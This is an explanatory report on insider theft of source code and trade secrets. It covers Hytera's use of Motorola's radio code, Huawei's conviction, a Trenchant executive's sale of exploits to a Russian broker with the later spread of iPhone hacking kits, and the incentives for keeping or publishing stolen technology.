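| Asset | Alleged recipient | Evidence of use | Known publication | Legal status |
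|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI infrastructure documents (Ding) | No transfer proved; he founded Zhisuan | Possible use in pitches; no product built | None known | Theft convictions stand; espionage convictions overturned; both sides appealing |
| xAI's source code (Li) | OpenAI, which denies receiving it | None public | None known | Allegation: civil suit against Li active in June 2026; suit against OpenAI dismissed for good |
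| xAI's source code (Fraiture) | OpenAI, which denies receiving it | None public | None known | Allegation in the dismissed suit against OpenAI |
| WeRide's self-driving code | AllRide | Inferred from fast development and radar position | None known | Preliminary civil finding, 2019 |
| Conversations at OpenAI (Alfozan) | None alleged | None alleged | None known | Charged with interception, October 2026; no reported plea by mid-October |

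## How long can stolen code stay in use inside a rival's products?

Stolen code can stay in use for about a decade, possibly longer. In 2010 Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, began selling models that contained Motorola's source code. Motorola did not sue until 2017, and Hytera kept selling the radios during the lawsuit. In 2025 a judge found that their replacements still relied on Motorola's work. On 24 November 2026, a New York jury convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets. Prosecutors said Huawei had sold routers containing code copied from Cisco, but it is much less clear how long Huawei used that code.

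### How Motorola's code got into Hytera's radios

Motorola and Hytera are the two main competitors in the world market for two-way radios, which governments and emergency services buy. Both make digital mobile radio (DMR) products, which follow shared software protocols so that different brands can communicate, and each adds its own features. Motorola had been developing the technology since the late 1980s, and in 2006 Hytera was struggling to build anything comparable.

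According to Judge Hamilton's appeal ruling in Motorola's lawsuit, *Motorola Sols., Inc. v. Hytera Commc'ns Corp* (2024), Hytera's chief executive, Chen Qingzhou, approached G.S. Kok, a Motorola engineer in Malaysia, in June 2007. Chen offered him 600,000 shares, worth about $2.5 million when Hytera later went public. Kok was surprised to find that Hytera had no working prototype after three years of work, according to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. He wrote that the company needed an "injection of subject matter experts", and Hytera hired two more Motorola engineers from Malaysia, Y.T. Kok and Sam Chia.

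For a time, Y.T. Kok worked for Motorola while secretly on Hytera's payroll. In June 2008 he downloaded more than a hundred Motorola documents to answer specific requests from Hytera about problems with its own radios. He and Chia eventually took more than 10,000 technical documents from Motorola's secure databases.

The files included source code and specifications that tell programmers what the software must do. Hytera could therefore insert Motorola's code where it fitted and work from the specifications elsewhere. Between 2010 and 2014 it launched a line of radios functionally indistinguishable from Motorola's.

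### Seven years of sales before the lawsuit

Hytera sold the radios openly around the world and demonstrated them at American trade shows. Like Sinovel's customers, its buyers would have received compiled code rather than source code. The shared protocols probably also helped hide the theft, because people expect DMR radios from different makers to do much the same things, which made the similarity weak evidence of theft.

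Motorola sued on 14 March 2017, about seven years after the first sales and almost nine years after Y.T. Kok's downloads. Hamilton's history of the case doesn't explain what made Motorola suspicious. Motorola Solutions' own list, *Legal Actions Against Hytera*, shows that the company filed a patent suit the same day, so it had probably been studying Hytera's products. Motorola added copyright claims over the code only in August 2018, which suggests that it first saw Hytera's source code through the lawsuit.

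Hytera kept selling the radios despite the lawsuit. Judge Charles Norgle, who presided over the trial, found that it sold them for nearly ten years, took in $734.1 million from them, and saved $73.6 million in research and development. Although the larger figure is revenue rather than profit, the gap suggests that Hytera gained more from reaching the market early than from saving on research.

Hytera's experts argued that it could have released its radios within six months without the stolen material. Judge Norgle did not find this credible. In January 2021, almost a year after the verdict, Hytera still had not released a comparable radio designed without Motorola's secrets.

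### What the shared bugs proved

Minor errors in Motorola's code appeared in exactly the same places in Hytera's. The two companies used the same protocols, which could explain some of the similar code but not the identical errors.

Hytera had rewritten some of the code to hide where it came from, and Norgle found that the company also took extensive measures to destroy evidence. Rewriting can defeat a simple search for matching text, but it is less effective at hiding a shared bug, because an engineer who has not noticed the bug will probably carry it over. Hytera's engineers also carelessly passed around Motorola's documents, some with a Hytera logo swapped in and some with Motorola's logo still on them.

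Hytera admitted at trial that it had copied the source code, and it did not contest its liability on appeal, so there is no real dispute that it used the code. Motorola claimed 21 trade secrets, 18 of them in the radios' software, but the jury had to find only that Hytera had misappropriated at least one, and it did not specify which of them appeared in the products. Norgle concluded that the jurors must have accepted all 21, because they awarded Motorola the full amount it was allowed to request.

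### The damages and the guilty plea

On 14 February 2020, after deliberating for about two hours, the jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million, including $418.8 million in punitive damages. Norgle later cut the total to $543.7 million. In July 2024 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, upheld the trade-secret part of the award, which was $135.8 million in compensation and $271.6 million in punitive damages. It ordered a substantial cut to the remaining $136.3 million, awarded for copyright infringement, because the Copyright Act does not cover Hytera's profits from foreign sales.

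Hytera (2025) asked the Supreme Court to rule that the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not cover foreign sales either. On 24 February 2025, the court refused to hear the case (U.S. Supreme Court, docket *No. 24-725*, 2025).

The trade-secret award covers only about three years of sales, because Motorola sought damages under the federal act from 11 May 2016, when the act took effect, to 30 June 2019. The award leaves out the first six years in which Hytera sold the radios.

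Hytera also pleaded guilty in January 2025 to conspiracy to steal trade secrets. A conspiracy conviction does not normally establish use, but Hytera admitted that people acting for it had agreed in 2008 to take Motorola's documents and source code, and had then used some of the information in products (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, *Chinese Telecommunications Company Pleads Guilty to Conspiring To Steal Technology*, 2025). It admitted conspiring to steal "at least one trade secret", which is much narrower than Norgle's reading of the civil verdict.

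In March 2026 Judge John Tharp fined Hytera $50 million, $10 million less than the maximum under its plea agreement, and put it on probation for five years. Tharp found that Motorola had lost $214 million in profits, but Hytera owed no further restitution because its payments in the civil case already covered that amount. *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, 2026) reports that G.S. Kok, who pleaded guilty in 2022, was still awaiting sentencing. Six other Hytera employees face arrest warrants.

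### The redesign that started from the old code

In December 2020, Norgle refused to ban the radios because a worldwide injunction could cause serious difficulties during the pandemic. He let Hytera keep selling them if it paid Motorola a royalty, which he later set at $80.32 per radio and $378.16 per repeater, a device that relays a radio's signal over an area. Like AMSC's licence to Sinovel, the order let the recipient keep using what it had stolen by paying for it. The Seventh Circuit later told the trial court to reconsider whether to ban the radios.

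Meanwhile, about 100 Hytera engineers were working on a replacement, the H-Series, which went on sale in October 2021. Hytera's representatives said the company had redesigned it "from the ground up" in a clean room. In a clean-room project, one team describes what the old code does, and a separate team writes new code from that description alone, so that nobody copies the original.

Hytera began with an unreleased version of its own software, rather than from scratch, and tried to remove the parts it thought were Motorola's. Andy Grimmett, one of the two leaders of the redesign, acknowledged that the starting code was "not clean" and that Motorola's trade secrets had influenced it. He reasonably explained that a fresh start would have meant throwing away a large body of Hytera's own software, which Motorola had never accused it of copying. After ten years of development, Hytera's work and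 Motorola's were hard to separate.

Motorola suspected the H-Series soon after its launch. In February 2022 it asked Norgle to add the new radios to the royalty order, but he refused because nobody had proved in court that they used Motorola's secrets. Motorola found stronger evidence through disclosure in its separate patent case against Hytera, and in February 2024 it asked the court to act. By then the H-Series had been on sale for more than two years.

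In August 2025 Judge Martha Pacold ruled that the H-Series was substantially the same as the old radios. She found that it had the same basic foundation and that Hytera was therefore still benefiting from Motorola's solutions to engineering problems. She ordered Hytera to pay $59.3 million in royalties and $11.2 million in interest. If she was right, Hytera was still profiting from the theft 15 years after it sold the first radios, though this is a looser kind of use than inserting Motorola's code directly. At a hearing in 2026 a Seventh Circuit panel "seemed unsure" that her ruling was correct, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign*. No decision on the appeal is known.

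### What the jury decided about Huawei

A federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms network equipment, on 10 of 12 counts after an 11-week trial and four days of deliberation (Davis, 2026, *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets*). The convictions were for conspiring to steal trade secrets, commit wire and bank fraud, violate American sanctions and launder money, and for several other fraud charges. Three Huawei affiliates were also defendants (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). Much of the case concerned business in Iran and what Huawei had told banks about it, so not all 10 convictions were for theft.

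The jury acquitted Huawei of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge. Prosecutors often use racketeering charges against organised crime, and here they argued that Huawei's thefts and frauds belonged to a single criminal enterprise. The split verdict suggests that jurors believed people at Huawei had agreed to steal trade secrets but doubted this wider claim. The verdict doesn't show which thefts they thought had happened.

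*Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) lists the victims named in court records as Cisco Systems, Motorola Solutions, T-Mobile, Quintel USA and Fujitsu. Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, told the jury that much of the material was already public and that prosecutors had relied on former employees "with a bone to pick". The defence blamed isolated wrongdoing by a few of Huawei's more than 200,000 employees. Heberlig called the acquittals a vindication and said Huawei would appeal the convictions. The court plans to sentence the company in September 2027, and the penalties could reach billions of dollars.

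### Which Huawei episodes involved insiders

Heberlig acknowledged that lines of Cisco's source code had turned up in Huawei's software more than two decades ago. He said that when the copying came to light, Huawei recalled the routers it had sold in the United States and offered customers Cisco routers instead. His acknowledgement is good evidence that Huawei used the code. But Sisak and Neumeister do not report how the code reached Huawei or how long the routers had been on sale, so we cannot tell from their report how long the use lasted, and the case may not have involved an insider.

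Quintel's case fits the definition of an insider better because Huawei was a prospective business partner. During joint venture talks, Huawei received confidential information about Quintel's technology for improving phone reception. Jurors saw evidence suggesting that a Huawei engineer then used that information in a patent application, according to Law360's *Huawei Used Joint Venture Talks For IP Heist, Jury Hears*.

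Patent offices normally publish applications, so the engineer may have made some of Quintel's information public in the course of using it. The applicant would have had a commercial reason to publish, since a patent gives its owner exclusive rights in return for disclosing the invention. A company that wants to use stolen source code gets no such benefit from publishing it.

In the T-Mobile episode, a Huawei worker allegedly took an arm of a phone-testing robot out of T-Mobile's laboratory so that it could be photographed and measured. The worker was an insider only if T-Mobile had allowed Huawei's staff into the laboratory. The trade-show episode did not require an insider. Prosecutors said a person working for Huawei slipped into a competitor's booth in Chicago and photographed the circuits inside a networking device. Neither episode involved source code, and Huawei's engineers would still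 have had to build something from the photographs and measurements.

### How owners find out that a rival is using their code

It is often easier to discover that someone took files than that a rival is using them. Google found Ding's uploads in its own logs, and xAI found Li's in the same way, but a company's logs do not cover what happens inside a competitor. These are the clearest cases in which stolen code reached a product:

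| Product | Time in use before the owner acted | What exposed or proved the use | Known publication of the source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinovel's turbines | About a month | A turbine kept running after AMSC's test software should have stopped it | None known |
| Hytera's first DMR radios | About seven years | First clue unclear; shared bugs later proved copying | None known |
| Hytera's H-Series | More than two years | Disclosure in a separate patent case; ruling under appeal | None known |
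| Huawei's routers | Unclear | First clue unclear; Huawei later acknowledged Cisco's code | None by Huawei known |

A product's odd behaviour can expose copying quickly, but this takes luck, as it did for AMSC. Hytera's radios gave Motorola no equally obvious clue, because they were meant to work as well as Motorola's.

An owner usually has to sue to see a rival's code, so shared bugs are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. The owner also needs enough evidence to keep the lawsuit going until the rival hands over its records. Motorola had that evidence, but xAI's suit against OpenAI failed before that stage.

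Witnesses can explain what a code comparison can't show, such as who asked for the files and why. But they often come forward late. G.S. Kok agreed to cooperate with prosecutors in 2022, two years after Motorola won its civil trial. Former employees may also have grievances, as Heberlig said of those who testified against Huawei. A witness with a grudge can still be right, especially if company emails support the testimony.

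Hytera's engineers had Motorola's source code for years without any known publication. More than 1,600 of the stolen documents were still in Hytera's databases at the time of the trial, over a decade after the downloads. The 2022 royalty order required Hytera to keep Motorola's secrets confidential. Like AMSC's licence, the order suggests that neither the court nor the companies knew of a public copy.

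### What makes long private use possible

Hytera, unlike Ding's tiny start-up, had a team of engineers who could use the stolen material. They had already spent years working on a DMR radio, so they knew which problems they could not solve and could ask for documents about them. They could also adapt the stolen code, disguise it and add features over the following decade.

The code also suited Hytera's products. Its radios followed the same protocols as Motorola's and did the same job, so it could use whole segments of code with few changes. A camera maker would have got much less from the same files, because code takes more work to move between products that differ more.

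Sales then gave Hytera money to develop the code and a reason to keep using it. According to Motorola's expert, Hytera put some of the money it had saved on research into extra features and used revenue from the radios to buy other companies. Most of the sales were outside the United States. Hytera told the Supreme Court that the judgment was based almost entirely on sales in China and other foreign countries.

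A company that earns most of its money abroad can defy an American court for some time. Hytera missed a July 2022 deadline to put about $49 million in royalties into escrow. In August 2023, Judge Pacold held the company in contempt and said she would ban it from selling two-way radio technology anywhere in the world until it complied. Hytera paid by early September, before the ban took effect.

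## Do buyers pass stolen technology on to others?

Some do, and brokers have the clearest reason to, because they make their money by reselling. Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools. Between 2022 and 2025 he sold at least eight of its software components to a Russian broker. He later recognised some of his code in tools that a South Korean broker had. The US Treasury says the Russian firm resold the stolen tools to at least one other user. In 2025 Google found that three separate groups had an iPhone hacking kit called Coruna. Two former employees have linked Coruna to Trenchant, but nobody has publicly shown that it came from Williams.

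### What Williams sold

Trenchant makes exploits, programs that use flaws in other software, usually to break into a device. It sells them only to the US government and select allies. Williams, an Australian who had once worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, could see everything on the secure network where Trenchant kept its code. Like AMSC's server in Klagenfurt, the network had no internet connection, but that does little to stop someone who has legitimate access and a portable drive. Williams copied the files in Washington and Sydney, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent them to the buyer in encrypted form.

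The buyer was Operation Zero, a Russian firm that publicly offers to buy exploits and resell them. Williams approached it in April 2022 under the name "John Taylor". Prosecutors said he chose it because it paid the highest prices on the open market, according to *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, an article on the cybersecurity news site Zero Day. It is unclear whether Operation Zero knew who he was.

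Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025), the charging document, covers seven secrets in the first count and one in the second. It includes no charge of economic espionage, even though the broker, Operation Zero, advertises the Russian government as a customer. Williams's lawyer argued that prosecutors had no evidence he "knew or intended" that the broker would resell the tools to any foreign government. The plea establishes that Williams took the components and transferred them to a broker, but not that the Russian state received them.

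There is less public evidence that anyone used the exploits. When Williams pleaded guilty, U.S. Attorney Jeanine Pirro said they "were likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. She did not name any victims, and prosecutors have never said publicly which devices or programs the eight tools were for.

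### What he earned and what Trenchant lost

Williams received $1.3 million from the sales, though his contracts were worth up to $4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Reports of what he made differ because some count the value of the contracts rather than what he received.

The gap arose because, under the contracts, Operation Zero generally paid a first instalment once it had confirmed that a tool worked, and agreed to pay more later if the tool kept working or Williams supplied updates. In one contract he promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. The initial price for the first tool was about $240,000, and a contract from December 2023 was worth $2 million. For the last tool, in June 2025, he was to receive $300,000 and then two payments of $100,000, but the FBI confronted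 him before the final one was due.

The Justice Department said Williams admitted that his actions had cost his employer $35 million. He had given the FBI that figure as his own estimate for two of the eight tools, so it could be too low for the whole theft, or wrong. Prosecutors asked the court to make him repay all of it. In May 2026 the court set restitution at $10 million, on top of $1.3 million he had already agreed to pay, Zero Day reported. Outsiders cannot check either the $35 million or the $10 million figure, because the company's evidence about its losses is sealed and the court cancelled the hearing on them.

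Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026, almost five times as long as Levandowski's sentence. Prosecutors had asked for nine years. They have not accused Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

### Why a broker resells and a manufacturer usually doesn't

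Sinovel and Hytera wanted stolen code so that they could sell their own turbines and radios. Sharing it with a competitor would have reduced the advantage it gave them. Sinovel may have passed the code on once, but to an affiliate, not a competitor.

Unlike a turbine maker, a broker makes its money by reselling what it buys. Suppose it pays $2 million for a tool and can sell copies for $1 million each. After one sale it is still down $1 million, and after four it has made a profit of $2 million. Each extra copy costs it almost nothing, so it has a strong reason to keep looking for customers.

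The broker also has a reason not to sell to everyone. An exploit works only until the maker of the targeted software fixes the flaw, and every additional user makes it more likely that someone will notice an attack and report it. If the tool appeared online, the software's maker could study it, and the broker would have little left to sell. The broker therefore often profits most by selling to several customers and keeping the tool from the public. A customer might pay extra for exclusive access, but would have trouble checking that the broker had not sold to others.

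Some customers also expose a tool sooner than others. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, describes how the US National Security Agency needs access to its targets for years, so it weighs the benefit of using an exploit against the risk of discovery. The FBI often needs access only until it makes an arrest, and may have to explain its methods in court. If a broker sells the same tool to a patient spy agency and a careless criminal gang, the gang may expose it and make it useless to both.

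Operation Zero's contracts gave Williams a similar interest in secrecy. Posting a tool online or selling it widely would probably have made it stop working sooner and cost him the later instalments. But the contracts gave him no control over what the broker did with its copy.

### What Williams saw in other hands

In October 2024, about two and a half years after the first sale, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company confirmed that a seller outside the United States was offering a component of one of its products. It then opened an internal investigation overseen by Williams, whom it had just promoted to general manager. The investigation led the company to fire one of his subordinates, who denied taking anything.

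The resale market thus exposed a theft that Trenchant's own security had missed. A manufacturer can hide stolen code inside a product, as Hytera did for years, but a broker has to tell potential customers what it has, and each time it does, word can get back to the owner.

The best evidence that a buyer passed stolen technology on comes from Williams himself. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* quotes a court document in which he admitted selling another tool "even after he recognized code he wrote and sold" to the Russian buyer. By then a South Korean broker was "utilizing" that code. Williams is unlikely to have misidentified his own code, and he had no obvious reason to invent a detail that made his conduct look worse.

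Based on his admission, Operation Zero may have sold the code directly to the South Korean broker or to someone in between. It is unclear whether this broker was the foreign seller that Trenchant learned about in October 2024, and whether "utilized" means that the broker used the code or resold it.

The Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, on the day of the sentencing. It said the firm had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026). The Treasury did not identify that user, who could be the South Korean broker or someone else. No court has tested the claim, but it fits Williams's admission and Operation Zero's advertised business.

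The sanctions were the first under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which the government later used against Ding's company, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the sanctions also covered a company in the United Arab Emirates that Zelenyuk allegedly controls, a second exploit broker that operates there and in Uzbekistan, and a suspected member of the Trickbot cybercrime gang. Trenchant's tools could have reached any of them through Operation Zero, but these connections are not evidence that they did.

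Operation Zero and at least one other party therefore probably held some of Trenchant's code at the same time, and none of the eight tools is known to have become public as a result. Stolen material can stay private while several parties hold it, which can make it harder for the owner to recover. AMSC could sign one agreement with Sinovel that covered most of the known use of its code, but Trenchant would first have to identify Operation Zero's customers, and then those customers' own customers.

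### One iPhone kit, three groups

Google published its findings on Coruna on 3 March 2026. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), researchers came across the kit three times in 2025:

- In February they captured parts of it when a customer of a surveillance company used it against selected targets.
- In the summer they found it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against selected iPhone users.
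- At the end of the year they found it on a large set of fake Chinese financial websites. A criminal group operating from China was using it to steal cryptocurrency from anyone who visited with a vulnerable iPhone.

The second group used the same underlying software and exploits as the first, so the groups almost certainly did not develop the kit independently. Neither group necessarily bought it from the other, because Google captured parts of the kit by observing attacks, and a capable hacker could do the same. But the criminals once deployed a version meant for developers, which still contained the kit's internal code names. That suggests they had obtained something closer to an original than a copy pieced together from attacks.

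Google said that how the kit spread "is unclear" but that the pattern suggested a market for "second hand" exploits. Such a market makes sense because an exploit loses value faster for some buyers than for others. Apple had fixed at least one of the flaws in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw Coruna. A spy agency whose target keeps their phone updated would need something newer. Cryptocurrency thieves can still profit as long as enough people have old software, so the holder of an ageing kit could sell it to them after better-funded customers had lost interest.

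### Whether Coruna came from Trenchant, and whether Williams sold it

These are separate claims, and the first has better evidence. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Both had known about the company's iPhone tools, but they spoke anonymously, and L3Harris is not known to have confirmed their account.

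Other evidence points to a well-funded Western developer. The code comments are in native English. iVerify, a phone-security company that had been tracking the kit independently, attributes it to the United States in its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) and says that someone leaked or stole it and that it was then resold. Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, compared Coruna's code with tools from a spying campaign it had uncovered in 2023 and concluded that some of the exploits had the same author. This links Coruna to an earlier kit but does not identify the company that built either of them or explain how outsiders obtained Coruna.

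The idea that Williams sold Coruna is mostly an inference. He sold Trenchant's tools to a Russian broker, and a suspected Russian group later used Coruna, which Trenchant may have built. The dates are compatible, because Coruna works on iPhone software released up to December 2023 and Williams was selling tools before and after that. Coruna contains 23 exploits and Williams sold at least eight components, but this mismatch does not rule him out, because Trenchant sold its products both whole and in parts.

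Still, no public document matches any of Williams's eight tools to Coruna. The kit could have leaked through one of Trenchant's legitimate customers, another insider, or the surveillance company whose customer was the first known user. Schneier on Security calls TechCrunch's account of how the United States lost control of the kit "speculation", then writes that a Trenchant employee seems to have sold it to the Russian government. That goes further than Williams's plea, in which he admitted selling unnamed tools to a broker. If investigators connect his sales to Coruna, they will have shown that tools stolen by one insider reached spies and ordinary criminals within a few years.

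### How private tools became public

Several groups had Coruna for at least most of 2025, and no public copy from that period is known. Blackcastle's *Coruna*, a technical analysis of the kit, refers to captured files that became publicly available in March 2026, after Google exposed the kit. This is a single, fairly obscure source, but it is reason enough not to call Coruna unpublished.

A second iPhone kit, DarkSword, took a similar course. Several groups used it, including the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna. A week after researchers identified it, a version leaked onto the internet, according to Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026). DarkSword is not known to have come from an insider, but it shows that a privately circulated tool can become public without the original thief or developer choosing to release it. Each new holder can leak the tool, and using it gives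 researchers a chance to capture it. Once researchers have exposed the tool and the software's maker has fixed the flaws, its holders also have less to lose from a leak.

By the autumn of 2026 criminals were using both the Coruna and DarkSword families of kits on a large scale. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes attacks that use malicious advertisements and hacked websites to steal passwords and cryptocurrency from vulnerable iPhones. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) traced one advertising operation, which used kits from both families, to more than 480 web domains between May and November. Its targets were in over 47 countries. It is unclear whether its operators bought their kits privately or built them from the public copies.

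## Why keep stolen technology secret, and when have insiders published it?

A company that obtains a rival's technology usually wants an advantage over competitors who lack it, and publishing the technology would give it to all of them. Publication would also alert the owner to the theft. An insider with no business to protect may have less reason to keep the technology secret. Yandex, the Russian internet company, blamed a former employee when its source code appeared online in 2023. A year later, an employee of a customer of Mistral, the French AI company, leaked a model that Mistral had trained.

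### What a recipient would lose by publishing

The usual defendant in a trade secret case is a competitor who took the secret for profit. The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) observes that such a defendant has "as much interest as the plaintiff has in keeping the secret" from honest competitors. A simple comparison of expected payoffs shows why. It needs four quantities:

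- The value of exclusive use (E) is what the recipient earns from the material while its other competitors lack it.
- The value after publication (P) is what the recipient gets from the material once anyone can have it, including any benefit from the publication itself.
- The chance of detection (d) is the probability that someone catches the recipient and makes it pay. It is d₁ for private use and d₂ for publication.
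- The penalty (L) is the total of fines, damages and legal costs if that happens.

Private use is then worth E − d₁L, and publication is worth P − d₂L. Suppose a lift manufacturer obtains a rival's control software. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any case:

| | Private use | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the material | $50 million | $5 million |
| Chance of detection | 20% | 60% |
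| Penalty if detected | $40 million | $40 million |
| Expected penalty | $8 million | $24 million |
| Expected payoff | $42 million | −$19 million |

The manufacturer is $61 million better off keeping the software private. Of that, $45 million comes from keeping its advantage over other lift makers and only $16 million from the lower risk of detection. It would therefore keep the software secret even if it faced no legal risk.

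The software keeps some value for the manufacturer after publication, because it still saves the cost of writing its own, but a seller would be left with much less. In February 2004, parts of the source code for two versions of Microsoft Windows appeared online, and William Genovese offered a copy for sale. He accepted $20 for it, according to Judge Pauley in *United States of America v. William P. Genovese, Jr*. The buyer was an investigator working for Microsoft who had proposed the price, so the sale is weak evidence of what the code would have fetched on the market. But someone with the only copy outside Microsoft would probably have asked for more.

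Publishing stolen technology makes detection more likely because the owner can compare the public copy with the recipient's product. Motorola apparently saw Hytera's code only after suing. If Hytera had posted the code online, Motorola could have found its own bugs in it years earlier.

### What would make publication pay

Publication is profitable for the recipient when its gain from publishing, P − E, is greater than the increase in its expected penalty, (d₂ − d₁)L. For the lift manufacturer, the value after publication would have to rise from $5 million to more than $66 million.

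To publish the software, the manufacturer would need a reason to want it public, or a way of publishing that is unlikely to be traced back to the manufacturer. Even if exclusive use were worth nothing, the manufacturer would expect to lose $19 million by publishing the software, compared with $8 million by keeping it secret.

Some companies do have a reason to publish stolen technology. A patent applicant has to disclose the invention, as the Huawei engineer may have done with Quintel's technology. A company that makes lift doors might gain if free control software helped new lift makers enter the market. The California court also describes an older case in which a company used stolen trade secrets to build a storage system for the US Navy, finished the job, and later published the secrets, presumably as its own expertise. By then it may have had little to gain from secrecy, and publishing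 could have improved its reputation.

An insider acting alone may have less reason to keep the technology secret. Suppose an engineer leaves the lift company with a copy of the software. She has no lifts to sell and knows no buyer for the software, so exclusive use is worth almost nothing to her. If embarrassing her former employer is worth $20,000 to her and she sees a 10% chance of a $100,000 penalty, publishing leaves her $10,000 ahead on average. At a 30% chance, it would leave her $10,000 behind.

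She could look for a buyer instead, but a buyer might turn her in, and a payment leaves a trail. Genovese was caught because he sold the code, first to Microsoft's investigator and then to an undercover agent. He complained to Poulsen (2004) that the authorities had charged him because they could not find the people who stole and released the code. He had an interest in saying so, but other people had released the code before he sold it, according to Fox News' *Conn. Man Gets Two Years for Selling Windows Source Code* (2015).

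The economic-benefit element of section 1832 adds to this difference, because an engineer who publishes only out of anger may not meet it. The engineer could still face a civil suit. Pauley relied partly on the economic-benefit element when he rejected Genovese's argument that the section restricted free speech.

### When publication ends a trade secret

Publishing a trade secret can end its legal protection, but a file can be online without being generally known. Pauley held that a secret survives a temporary, accidental or illicit release as long as it does not become generally known or easy to find by proper means. Genovese had called the Windows code "jacked" and told readers they could find it elsewhere if they looked hard. Pauley thought this suggested that Genovese knew the code was stolen and still scarce.

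The California case reached the opposite result because the material spread so fast. It concerned DeCSS, a program for unscrambling DVDs that appeared online in October 1999. The presumed author was a Norwegian who had reverse-engineered a licensed company's software, so this was not an insider leak. By the time the film and electronics industries' licensing body sued on 27 December, hundreds of websites had posted the program. The court reversed an order against posting it because such an order cannot protect information that is no longer secret.

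The same court said that an obscure or short-lived posting does not necessarily destroy a secret if the people who could profit from it never see it. Other courts may be stricter. An archived Department of Justice guide for prosecutors cites a ruling that an anonymous posting can end protection even if it is online very briefly. An owner therefore has good reason to get a leaked file removed quickly, before competitors find it.

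Legal action can also make a secret spread further. The DeCSS lawsuit angered many programmers, and some set out to spread the code as widely as possible before trial. They handed out disks at the courthouse, printed parts of the code on T-shirts and held contests for new ways to distribute it.

Publication does not free the original thief from liability. In the Navy case, the court accepted that other people might be free to copy the material after its release, but held that the company that misappropriated it could still be liable. This makes publication an even worse deal for a company like the lift manufacturer. Its innocent competitors could use the ideas for free, while it could still owe damages for taking them. (They could not necessarily copy the code itself, because copyright survives publication.)

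### Why a trial need not reveal the secret

If suing meant publishing the secret, many owners would stay silent, and recipients would have less to fear. The Department of Justice's *1139. Confidentiality*, another archived guide, describes how owners want the thief punished but suspect that a prosecution will make the secret public. Congress responded with section 1835, which requires courts to make whatever orders are "necessary and appropriate to preserve the confidentiality of trade secrets", subject to the ordinary rules of procedure and evidence.

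Courts do this mainly in two ways. A protective order limits who can see the material the two sides exchange and what they can do with it. It might allow the other side's lawyers, but not its engineers, to read a file. Sealing keeps a document filed with the court out of the public record. A judge can also close part of a hearing, despite the defendant's right to a public trial, if openness would probably cause irreparable injury and closing it would disrupt the case very little.

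Prosecutors in a conspiracy case do not have to prove that the information was actually a trade secret, so even the defence may not need to see it. Congress intended section 1835 to protect the information in that situation too, according to the legislative history quoted in IPWatchdog's *Defending Trade Secrets with Protective Orders* (2020).

The section also protects owners in criminal cases. Under the text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, a court must let the owner explain in a sealed filing why it wants the information kept confidential before ordering disclosure. Information disclosed in connection with a prosecution keeps its protection unless the owner expressly agrees to give it up.

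This last guarantee does not cover civil suits, where a mistake can damage the owner's case. *When Trade Secrets Meet Public Record* (Murray, 2026) describes how WorldVue, a hotel technology company in Texas, accused a competitor of taking its customer lists. At a hearing in February 2026, WorldVue's lawyers introduced a spreadsheet of the alleged secrets without first asking the judge to seal the courtroom. They withdrew it when they realised the problem, but then had no evidence of the secrets. The judge lifted the restraining order WorldVue had won and ruled against the company, which appealed the same day.

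Judges can also refuse to seal court filings. They usually demand stronger reasons for sealing than for limiting what the parties do with material they exchange, according to a case-law study on the U.S. Courts website. Murray says judges are becoming more sceptical, and cites a federal judge in Delaware who denied an unopposed request in 2024. Owners can usually sue without publishing their secrets, but they need to ask for protection early and explain exactly what would harm them.

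### Yandex's source code

In January 2023 someone posted a link to 44.7 gigabytes of Yandex's files on BreachForums, a forum popular with cybercriminals. The files contained the code behind the company's search engine, maps, taxi service, email and many other products. They included no trained AI models, according to zabuqasem's *Yandex Services Source Code Leak*.

Yandex said that a former employee had leaked the code and that nobody had hacked its systems, according to Vumetric's *Yandex denies hack, blames source code leak on former employee* (2023). This is plausible, but Yandex was still investigating when it said so, and a company may find it less embarrassing to blame a former employee than to admit a break-in. No one is known to have publicly identified the leaker.

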